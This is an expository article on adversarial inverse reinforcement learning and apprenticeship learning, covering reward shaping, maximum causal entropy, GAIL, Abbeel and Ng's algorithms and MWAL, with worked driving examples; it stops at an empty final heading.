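# Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Recovering Rewards from Demonstrations, from Abbeel and Ng to Fu et al.

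## Learning from demonstrations, and why they do not fix the reward

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of an expert doing a task to train a program to behave like the expert. The methods also try to recover a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions that would explain the expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward. The methods are called adversarial because a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the program's, while the program trains to make the two indistinguishable.

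Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the best-known version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, usually called AIRL, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but the underlying problem is older. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two reasons for inferring a reward from observed behaviour: to acquire a skill from someone who has it, and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also identified the main obstacle, degeneracy, which means that many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. A program can therefore imitate an expert closely and still infer a reward that is not the expert's.

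### A car behind a lorry

The theory describes a task as a Markov decision process. For example, a car overtaking a slow lorry can be in three *states*: behind the lorry, beside it in the overtaking lane, or clear of it. The driver has two *actions*, advance and hold. The *dynamics* T(s'|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s'. Here they are deterministic. Advancing moves the car one state along, holding leaves it where it is, and a car that is clear stays clear. The *reward* r is a number for each step, here −1 behind or beside the lorry and 0 once clear. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

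A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The *value* V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards under a given policy. With γ = 0.9 and a driver who always advances, V is 0 when clear, −1 beside the lorry, and −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 behind it. The *action value* Q(s,a) is what the driver can expect from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

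Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summing over next states s'.

Holding for one step behind the lorry has Q = −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71. The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is −0.81 for holding and 0 for advancing. A policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state has a positive advantage, as is the case here.

### Copying actions or inferring a reward

The simplest way to learn from a driver is to copy their actions. *Behaviour cloning* treats each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as the correct output, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a car that learns to turn right at a particular intersection. Cloning's well-known weakness is compounding error. A small mistake takes the car somewhere the expert never went, where the policy has no data, so the next mistake is likely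 to be larger. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that cloning therefore tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, whereas IRL avoids the problem by scoring whole trajectories.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the original argument for learning a reward, which went beyond accuracy. Its example was motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, a slight liking for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down the weights for these factors. Replaying a recorded drive would not work, because the traffic is different each time. They proposed learning the reward instead, because the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that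 the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A reward can be a few numbers that a learner optimises again on a new road, whereas a policy has to specify what to do in every situation.

Inverse reinforcement learning can produce useful behaviour at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters. Its developers fitted it to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16–24 per cent. But the fitted reward can improve routes without being the travellers' own, which it would need to be to carry over to new environments.

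### Two ambiguities

Fu and colleagues separate two reasons why demonstrations leave the reward open.

Many policies can fit the same data. A driver who advanced in nine out of ten recorded cases might have a policy that advances with probability 0.9, or 0.85, and the recordings do not show what the driver would do in states they never reached. More data narrows the range of policies that fit.

Many rewards can also fit the same policy, and more data of the same kind does not narrow them down. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every state has the same reward c, every policy earns c/(1 − γ) and is therefore optimal. Sitting behind the lorry for ever is as good as overtaking it, so a constant reward fits any driver's behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also does not change which policies are optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state in *Identifiability in inverse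 reinforcement learning* that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

### Reward shaping

The most important family of equivalent rewards came out of a practical problem. Engineers often add rewards as hints to speed up learning, and the hints can backfire. Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. If it also gains three points for every move in the right direction, it scores more by riding in a circle and collecting the bonus on each lap than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported this behaviour in 1998. Their bicycle agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

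Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r with

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The rewards r and r' then have the same optimal policies. They also proved that any other transformation, apart from positive scaling, can produce a suboptimal policy unless one makes further assumptions about the decision process.

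This is because the added terms almost all cancel over a whole trajectory. They are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, so each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For bounded Φ, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the driver started but not on what the driver does. In terms of values, Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), so the advantages do not change.

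The lorry makes a small check possible. Set Φ = 2 beside the lorry and 0 in the other two states.

| State and action | Next state | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, advance | beside | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 0.8 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Behind, hold | behind | −1 | −1 + 0 − 0 = −1 | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| Beside, advance | clear | −1 | −1 + 0 − 2 = −3 | −1 | −3 |
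| Beside, hold | beside | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −1.2 | −1.9 | −3.9 |

Under the shaped rewards, advancing still beats holding by 0.81 behind the lorry and by 0.9 beside it, the same margins as before, even though these rewards look like the preferences of a different driver who enjoys pulling out and hates finishing the manoeuvre. We therefore can't distinguish the two rewards from recordings of an optimal driver on this road.

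The difference appears when the dynamics change. Suppose the learned reward is the shaped column of the table, stored as a score for each state and action, and is used in a car whose two controls are swapped, so that "advance" keeps the car in place and "hold" moves it on. Under the original reward, the best driver uses the opposite controls and overtakes. Under the shaped reward, pressing "advance" behind the lorry earns 0.8 at every step for ever, worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 in total, while getting past the lorry is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1.2) = −2.08, so the best policy is to stay behind the lorry permanently.

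Fu and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. A shaped reward that depends only on state and action includes the potential of the *expected* next state, so it has the old dynamics built into it. If the reward also took the actual next state as an input, the potentials would still cancel in the rewired car. They call a reward *disentangled* when it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set. Separate theorems cover when an algorithm can find such a reward.

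Safety researchers care whether a learned reward is the demonstrator's own because a system that optimises the wrong reward in new conditions may competently pursue something the demonstrator never wanted. Good performance in the original conditions does not reveal the error, since the wrong reward and the right one produce the same behaviour there.

### The maximum causal entropy model

To infer a reward from actions, an algorithm needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule for how the demonstrator's reward produces their actions. A single mistake in the recordings contradicts the obvious rule, that experts always act optimally. Most modern methods, including AIRL, use a softer rule that Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010. Gleave and Toyer (2022) give the full derivation in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

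The model supposes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the expert is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. In a single state the expert therefore picks probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], summing over actions.

At the maximum, the quantity in square brackets must be the same for every action, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would raise the total. That common number is the value of the state, V(s). So log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), or

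π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The probabilities must add up to 1, which gives V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a). The formula for Q is the same as before, with this "soft" V in place of the ordinary one. The expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q, so an action whose Q is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. With two actions, the split is roughly 73% to 27%.

"Causal" means that the entropy at each step is conditioned only on what the expert knows at that moment. Gleave and Toyer explain that the plain entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

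This model deals with the first ambiguity by picking out a single policy. Ziebart's principle is to choose the policy with the highest causal entropy among all those that match the demonstrations on certain chosen averages. The model also gives every recorded action some probability, so the algorithm can treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes.

It remains an assumption about the expert, and an odd one if taken literally. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, remark that it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that each person takes the best action given passing likes and dislikes that the observer cannot see. If these follow the extreme value distribution, which is bell-like, the probability of each choice is proportional to exp Q. Other rules are also used. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement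 Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) compares perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy and a "Boltzmann" rule, and under each one a whole set of rewards still fits the expert. People whose errors are systematic fit none of these rules well, which is a separate problem.

The second ambiguity remains almost entirely. The model does rule out a constant reward for a purposeful driver, because with two actions in every state, a constant reward now predicts that the driver takes each with equal probability. But shaped rewards still fit the demonstrations equally well, because shaping lowers Q and V by the same Φ(s) and the policy depends only on Q − V.

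One reward in the shaping family can be built just by copying the expert. A policy π is fitted to the demonstrations by behaviour cloning, and the reward is defined as r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The sum of exp r over actions is the sum of the probabilities, which is 1, so V = log 1 = 0 in every state, Q equals r, and exp(Q − V) gives back π exactly. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this reward, then needs an extra normalising condition to single out one reward. Rawat and Rust show that log π is the true reward shaped with the expert's own value function as the potential, which makes it the expert's advantage. Since copying the expert is enough to fit the data perfectly, a perfect fit is not evidence that a method has found the expert's reward.

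### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon reasonably asked why we should learn a reward if the aim is to act like the expert, since learning one takes a lot of computation and the reward does not directly specify how to act. Their method, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), is the direct ancestor of AIRL.

GAIL starts with a set of expert trajectories, a randomly initialized policy and a classifier, the *discriminator*, whose output D(s,a) is the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels.) The learner runs its current policy in the environment to collect new trajectories. GAIL then trains the discriminator for one step to distinguish the new state-action pairs from the expert's. Next, it updates the policy with one reinforcement-learning step, using −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward, which is high for pairs that the discriminator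 rates as likely to be the expert's. GAIL limits the size of this step so that noisy estimates don't change the policy too much. It then repeats the loop with fresh trajectories. The goal is to match the expert's *occupancy measure*, which means visiting each state-action pair as often as the expert does, with later visits discounted.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks against behaviour cloning and two older apprenticeship methods. On the hardest task, making a three-dimensional humanoid walk, cloning never got above 60 per cent of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Cloning needed less data on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts from the true reward had taken.

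The training signal disappears once the learner's behaviour matches the expert's. Fu and colleagues point out that the optimal discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair. The reward, −log(1 − 0.5), is therefore the same everywhere, and every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

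## Apprenticeship learning by matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng used the term *apprenticeship learning* for finding a policy that performs about as well as an expert on a reward the learner never sees. They showed that a learner can do this by matching a short list of the expert's averages, such as the share of time a driver spends in each lane. This is far less than the expert's whole occupancy measure, which GAIL set out to match twelve years later. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guesses a reward, trains a policy on it, compares the policy's averages with the expert's, and corrects the guess.

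### Why averages are enough

The designer first chooses k *features*, numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. Together they form a vector φ(s). Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features,

R*(s) = w*·φ(s) = w*₁φ₁(s) + … + w*ₖφₖ(s).

The learner knows the features but not the weights w*. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The expert should be trying to maximise this reward, but need not succeed.

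The *feature expectations* of a policy are the expected discounted sums of the features when the learner follows it:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Since the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of a policy is w*·μ(π). Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same expected return whatever the weights are, even if they drive quite differently from moment to moment.

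Policies that nearly match also earn nearly the same. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations and suppose the learner finds a policy π whose μ(π) lies within a distance ε of μ_E. The difference in return is then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| = |w*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because the length of w* cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. The argument holds for any such weights, so the learner loses no more than ε even without working out what the expert wants.

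If the designer has left something out of the features, the true reward is w*·φ(s) + η(s), where η is the part that no weighting of the features can express. Abbeel and Ng state that the extra loss is then at most proportional to the largest value of |η|, written ‖η‖∞. At each step, η can raise the expert's reward by up to ‖η‖∞ and lower the learner's by the same amount. Discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the extra loss is at most 2‖η‖∞/(1 − γ). The same term appears in a theorem in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). With γ = 0.99, an omission worth 0.01 per step adds at most 2 to the loss, on a scale where the best conceivable return is 100. The bound is reassuring only when the omission is small. If the features leave out pedestrians, for example, η is large in the states that matter most and the bound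 guarantees very little.

### Guessing a reward and correcting the guess

Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of the algorithm. The *max-margin* version works as follows.

1. Start with any policy π⁽⁰⁾ and compute its feature expectations μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), compute its feature expectations and go back to step 2.

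Step 2 maximises t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ⁽ʲ⁾ + t for every earlier policy j. A support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, solves the same problem to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here one group is the expert's single point, μ_E, and the other is the learner's points, μ⁽ʲ⁾.

When the loop stops, no weights exist under which the expert outperforms all of the learner's policies by more than ε. The algorithm outputs a set of policies, and possibly none of them behaves much like the expert. Abbeel and Ng suggest either having a person pick an acceptable policy, which requires inspecting no more than k + 1 of them, or mixing the policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members', so with suitable probabilities they are within ε of the expert's.

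The *projection* version needs no such optimisation in step 2. It tracks one point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses the gap between it and the expert's as the next guess, w = μ_E − μ̄. After finding the best policy for that guess, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and the new policy's μ.

A driving example with two features, right lane and collision, shows one step of this. Multiply feature expectations by 1 − γ, so that they read as shares of (discounted) time. The expert is at (0.7, 0.1), in the right lane 70 per cent of the time and colliding 10 per cent of the time. The learner's first policy is at (0.2, 0.5). The first guess is the difference, w = (0.5, −0.4), which rewards the right lane and punishes collisions. Suppose the best policy for this reward stays in the right lane permanently and collides 30 per cent of the time, (1.0,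 0.3). The line from the first policy to this one has direction (0.8, −0.2), and the nearest point to the expert lies a fraction

(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.48 / 0.68 ≈ 0.706

of the way along it. The mixture therefore uses the new policy on about 71 per cent of drives and the old one on the rest, which gives averages of about (0.765, 0.359). The next guess is (0.7, 0.1) − (0.765, 0.359) ≈ (−0.065, −0.259).

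This guess penalises the right lane, where the expert spends most of the time. It does so because the mixture is already in the right lane 76 per cent of the time, slightly too much. If the best policy for the second guess turns out to be (0.4, 0), one more step reverses the sign again:

| Latest policy | Mixture so far | Distance to expert | Next guess for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.640 | (0.5, −0.4) |
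| (1.0, 0.3) | (0.765, 0.359) | 0.267 | (−0.065, −0.259) |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.602, 0.199) | 0.139 | (0.098, −0.099) |

Each set of weights is a search direction that describes how the current mixture differs from the expert. A designer who mistook the second set for the driver's preferences would build a car that avoids the right lane. Abbeel and Ng stated that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations and that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward.

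The mixture is also odd because it matches a careful driver's averages by following one bad policy on some days and a different bad policy on others. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) uses a theorem of Syed, Bowling and Schapire that converts any mixture into a single randomised policy with the same averages. In each state, this policy picks actions in proportion to how often the mixture takes them there. Many policies still match the same averages, and the maximum causal entropy principle is one way to choose among them.

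### How many steps and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The starting distance to the expert is at most √k/(1 − γ), and for as long as the distance exceeds ε, each iteration multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²), a number slightly below 1. The bound follows from counting how many such multiplications bring the distance down to ε.

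In practice the learner has to estimate μ_E from recordings. To come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Both bounds depend on the number of features and not on the number of states, which is their main attraction, since a road has vastly more possible states than a driver has concerns. But they are loose. With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence, the second formula asks for about 19,000 demonstrations, and the expression behind the first allows about 11,000 iterations. The driving experiment used 15 features, one demonstration per style and 30 iterations.

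Later work tightened both bounds. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a sample bound for their own algorithm that grows only with the logarithm of k, and said they believed the analysis applied to the projection method too. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm from the iteration bound by recognising that the projection method is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation procedure from 1956. The feature expectations of all policies form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. There are far too many corners to list, but Frank–Wolfe only needs to find the best corner in a given direction, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

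In the worked example, the poor first policy stays in the mixture and its share shrinks only gradually. Zahavy and colleagues used the same view to improve the method, adding "away steps" that take weight off earlier policies that have stopped helping. The number of iterations then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², though the constant depends on the shape of the solid, and they could not bound that constant from the task itself. This version converged clearly faster in a small gridworld and a driving simulator.

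### A gridworld and five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a 128 by 128 grid, where each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, gave a few of them random positive rewards and used one feature per region. The projection version converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

They also varied the number of demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three ways of copying actions directly. The first repeated the expert's action in each cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two chose actions region by region, from the expert's action frequencies or by majority vote. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations. The first copying method needed far more, and the region-by-region policies never came close because they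 were too crude. The test favoured apprenticeship learning in two ways. They built the true reward as a weighted sum of the features, and they scored the algorithm by the best policy in the returned set, which a user who does not know the reward cannot identify for certain.

The driving test had no true reward. The simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Ten features recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, and the other five recorded the simulated car's position across the road. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Abbeel and Ng then ran the algorithm for 30 iterations per style and picked a policy for each by inspection.

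The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. Two other styles kept to the right, one swerving off the road to avoid cars and the other returning to the road to hit them, and the fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone. The collision feature came out as follows for the first two:

| Style | Demonstrator | Learned policy |
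|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 |

The method copied the nasty driver, who hit cars, as faithfully as the careful one. This follows from the mathematics, since the algorithm takes μ_E as its target and includes no test of whether that target is good. The match was looser on other features. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the copy spent 32 per cent there.

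Abbeel and Ng also published the weights that produced each chosen policy, and remarked that they generally made intuitive sense. For the nice driver, the weights penalize collisions and favour the right lane over the other two. The middle-lane driver's weights are harder to interpret as preferences, because they penalize the right lane (−0.51) almost twice as heavily as the left (−0.28), although that driver was not instructed to prefer either one.

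### The reward as a classifier

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls these weights a classifier, while Abbeel and Ng call them a reward function. He thinks both names are reasonable but prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded. He describes the algorithm as a contest among three characters: Hugh, the human expert; Arthur, the learner; and Eva, who produces a classifier that distinguishes Hugh from every strategy Arthur has tried. Arthur then looks for a policy that Eva's classifier labels as Hugh.

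His reading explains the change of sign in the worked example. The weights (−0.065, −0.259) are plainly wrong as a description of what the driver likes, but they correctly distinguish the driver from the current mixture, because the driver spends a little less time in the right lane and much less time colliding. GAIL's discriminator also separates the expert from the learner, but it uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

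Christiano's main concern is a learner that cannot do everything the expert does. Abbeel and Ng's convergence argument requires that the learner be able to match the expert's averages. In his counterexample, a video game, the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot learn to. Eva may then settle on the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner trained to get stars may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human.

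Whether this happens depends on whether the user keeps the mixture of policies or the final guess at the reward weights. For example, suppose the two features are points and stars, and the human averages (0.8, 0.5). If none of the learner's policies ever gets a star, the star weight makes no difference between them, and the projection method brings the mixture to (0.8, 0), which matches the human on points. The final guess is then (0, 0.5), which rewards only stars, so an agent trained on it has no reason to score points.

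The problem is worse if the learner occasionally gets a star when it chases them. Suppose playing for points gives averages of (0.8, 0) and chasing stars gives (0.1, 0.2). The closest mixture to the human chases stars on 19 per cent of runs and has averages of about (0.67, 0.04), so it gives up points to match the human slightly better. The final guess at the reward weights is about (0.13, 0.46), which gives both styles exactly the same reward. An agent trained on that reward could well chase stars and score only an eighth of the points it was capable of. Christiano's objection therefore holds fully for the final reward and partly for the mixture. A person choosing a policy by inspection might avoid the problem if they noticed it and the set contained a good policy.

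Real systems often face this problem. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a self-driving car that cannot read hand gestures at a junction and a humanoid robot that cannot jump high enough to dunk a basketball and should learn a lay-up instead. They prove that one algorithm's loss relative to the expert is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the distance between the expert's occupancy measure and the nearest one the learner can achieve, plus an error that shrinks with more data. However, the algorithm requires the dynamics as input and must compare every pair of policies, which is impossible when the policies are neural networks. The bound is also of little use in the star game, where the learner may play very differently from the human and still score as well.

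Some efficient methods start practice runs from states in the expert's recordings, which wastes effort if the learner can never reach those states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues proposed starting the runs from states visited by a policy the learner could carry out. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a barrier across the expert's route. Of the methods that learned by interacting with the maze, only theirs solved it. However, it had considerable help, because the starting states came from the best policy available to the learner, which a designer would not normally have.

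### Asking the expert to adapt

Christiano proposes changing the demonstrations. The human inspects the classifier, either by reading its weights or by playing and watching which behavior it labels human, and then tries to score as highly as possible while looking like the machine. In the star game, the human stops collecting stars. Eva then learns a new classifier, and they repeat the process until she can no longer tell the two apart.

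Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* develops this into a general procedure and explains why it might appeal to people worried about safety. Arthur only tries to pass as Hugh, and Eva only tries to tell them apart, so neither AI system optimises for an outcome in the world, and the human still decides how to achieve the task. But Arthur can learn only what lies in the "intersection" of his and Hugh's abilities, meaning what both can do in ways that Eva cannot distinguish. This may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving.

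The remedy also needs a demonstrator who is available for several rounds and can understand the classifier. Many applications learn from old recordings and have no demonstrator available to adapt. Understanding the classifier is plausible with 15 driving weights, but with a neural network it requires a kind of transparency that, as Christiano concedes in Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, is hard to assess without trying it. He suggests that AI assistants could help the human imitate the machine, for example by letting the human steer an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X".

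### Whether the copy can beat the expert

Christiano also claims that Abbeel and Ng's framework "will never achieve a higher performance than the expert" and will copy every quirk that a weighted sum of the features can measure. Abbeel and Ng conclude that their policy's performance will be "comparable to or better than that of the expert". These claims don't contradict each other because they are about different outputs.

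For the matched mixture, Christiano is right up to the tolerance ε. The bound |w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ε applies in both directions, so the mixture can beat the expert by at most ε. Syed and Schapire likewise write that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert and "also almost as badly". This is because the class of possible rewards is symmetric. If it contains the weights w, it also contains −w, and a policy that does at least as well as the expert under both must have exactly the expert's average in that direction. For example, if one reward penalizes collisions and its opposite favors them, the learner must collide exactly as often as the expert to do at least as well under both.

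For the set of policies, Abbeel and Ng guarantee that whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the set does at most ε worse than the expert. The guarantee doesn't limit how much better than the expert that policy can do. Suppose the driver's true weights in the worked example are 0.8 for the right lane and −0.2 for collisions. The expert then earns 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54, while the policy at (1.0, 0.3) earns 0.74. This may have happened with the nasty driving style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The policy that Abbeel and Ng picked by inspection hit cars more often than the demonstrator did.

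A policy in the mixture can do better than the expert, but somebody has to pick it out, and the algorithm provides no way to recognise it. The policies in a matched mixture average roughly the expert's return, so any that do better are offset by others that do worse. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the true reward or a person's judgement of the behaviour. Syed and Schapire's 2007 method is not limited to matching the expert, because it assumes that the designer has some of that knowledge, namely which features are good and which are bad.

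## Imitation as a game between a policy and a critic

Abbeel and Ng's matched mixture is tied to the expert's performance because their method allows opposite rewards. Syed and Schapire ruled these out by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of a feature is never bad. They treated apprenticeship learning as a game between the learner and an opponent who picks the reward. GAIL and most later adversarial methods use the same game but let the opponent pick from a wider set of rewards.

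### A game with known signs

The opponent, or *critic*, chooses weights w that are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner chooses a policy π, or a mixture of policies. The payoff is the learner's return minus the expert's under the critic's reward,

w·(μ(π) − μ_E),

which the learner tries to make large and the critic tries to make small. Features can now range from −1 to 1, so a designer can enter something bad, such as collisions, with a minus sign.

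The *game value*, v*, is the largest payoff the learner can guarantee against every critic. It is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem v* stays the same if the critic moves first, and the learner can then reply with an optimal policy for the critic's reward, which no expert can beat. If v* is positive, the learner beats the expert under every reward that fits the assumed signs.

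For example, suppose two features are good and the expert scores (0.5, 0.3), again as shares of discounted time. Policy A scores (0.9, 0.2) and policy B scores (0.4, 0.8). Each trails the expert by 0.1 on one feature, so a critic that put all the weight on that feature would score the policy below the expert. But if the learner uses A on a fraction p of runs and B on the rest, it leads the expert by 0.5p − 0.1 on the first feature and 0.5 − 0.6p on the second. The smaller lead is largest when the two are equal, at p = 6/11 ≈ 0.545. The mixture then scores about (0.673, 0.473) and beats the expert by about 0.173 on both features. The learner cannot guarantee a larger lead, because if the critic uses weights (6/11, 5/11), A, B and every mixture of them lead by only about 0.173.

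### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A real task has too many policies to list, so Syed and Schapire adapted an algorithm by Freund and Schapire that can solve very large games. Their version is called MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning).

1. Give all k features equal weight.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and compute its feature expectations μ.
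3. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β^g(i), where g(i) = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, return a mixture that uses each of the T policies equally often.

The number β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) is below 1, and g(i) increases with the learner's lead over the expert on feature i. Weight therefore moves towards the features on which the learner does worst compared with the expert.

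In the example with T = 100, β is about 0.895. Policy B is the best reply for the first 11 rounds, while the weight on the first feature rises from 0.5 to just over 6/11. Policy A then becomes the best reply, and the two mostly alternate after that. A is the best reply in 49 rounds and B in 51, so the final mixture exceeds the expert by 0.145 on the first feature and 0.206 on the second. With more rounds, both margins approach 0.173.

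Syed and Schapire proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the mixture's return is at least

(expert's return) + v* − ε,

if the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε′ is ε/3 when the features can express the true reward and the other approximation errors are negligible. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this one only limits how much worse than the expert the learner can be. The number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k. The table shows both guarantees for a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence.

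| Features | Iterations, 2004 | Iterations, 2007 | Demonstrations, 2004 | Demonstrations, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 19,000 | 11,500 |
| 150 | 144,000 | 20,000 | 261,000 | 15,700 |

The faster growth rate saves no iterations with the 15 features of Abbeel and Ng's driving task, but it matters when there are many more features.

### Learning from a fast driver and a bad one

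Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator like Abbeel and Ng's. They used three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, each signed so that higher values are better. One demonstrator drove at top speed and did not care about collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They also ran MWAL with no demonstrator by setting μ_E to zero.

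| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm copied the bad driver's faults exactly, while MWAL learned to drive safely from the same recordings. But MWAL produced the same results with no recordings at all, so it seems to have learned nothing from the bad driver. The fast driver made MWAL less safe than it was with no expert, when it avoided collisions entirely. Since that driver was already at top speed, a learner that slowed down would lose to a critic that put all the weight on speed. MWAL therefore kept the speed and halved the collisions.

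### When an assumed sign is wrong

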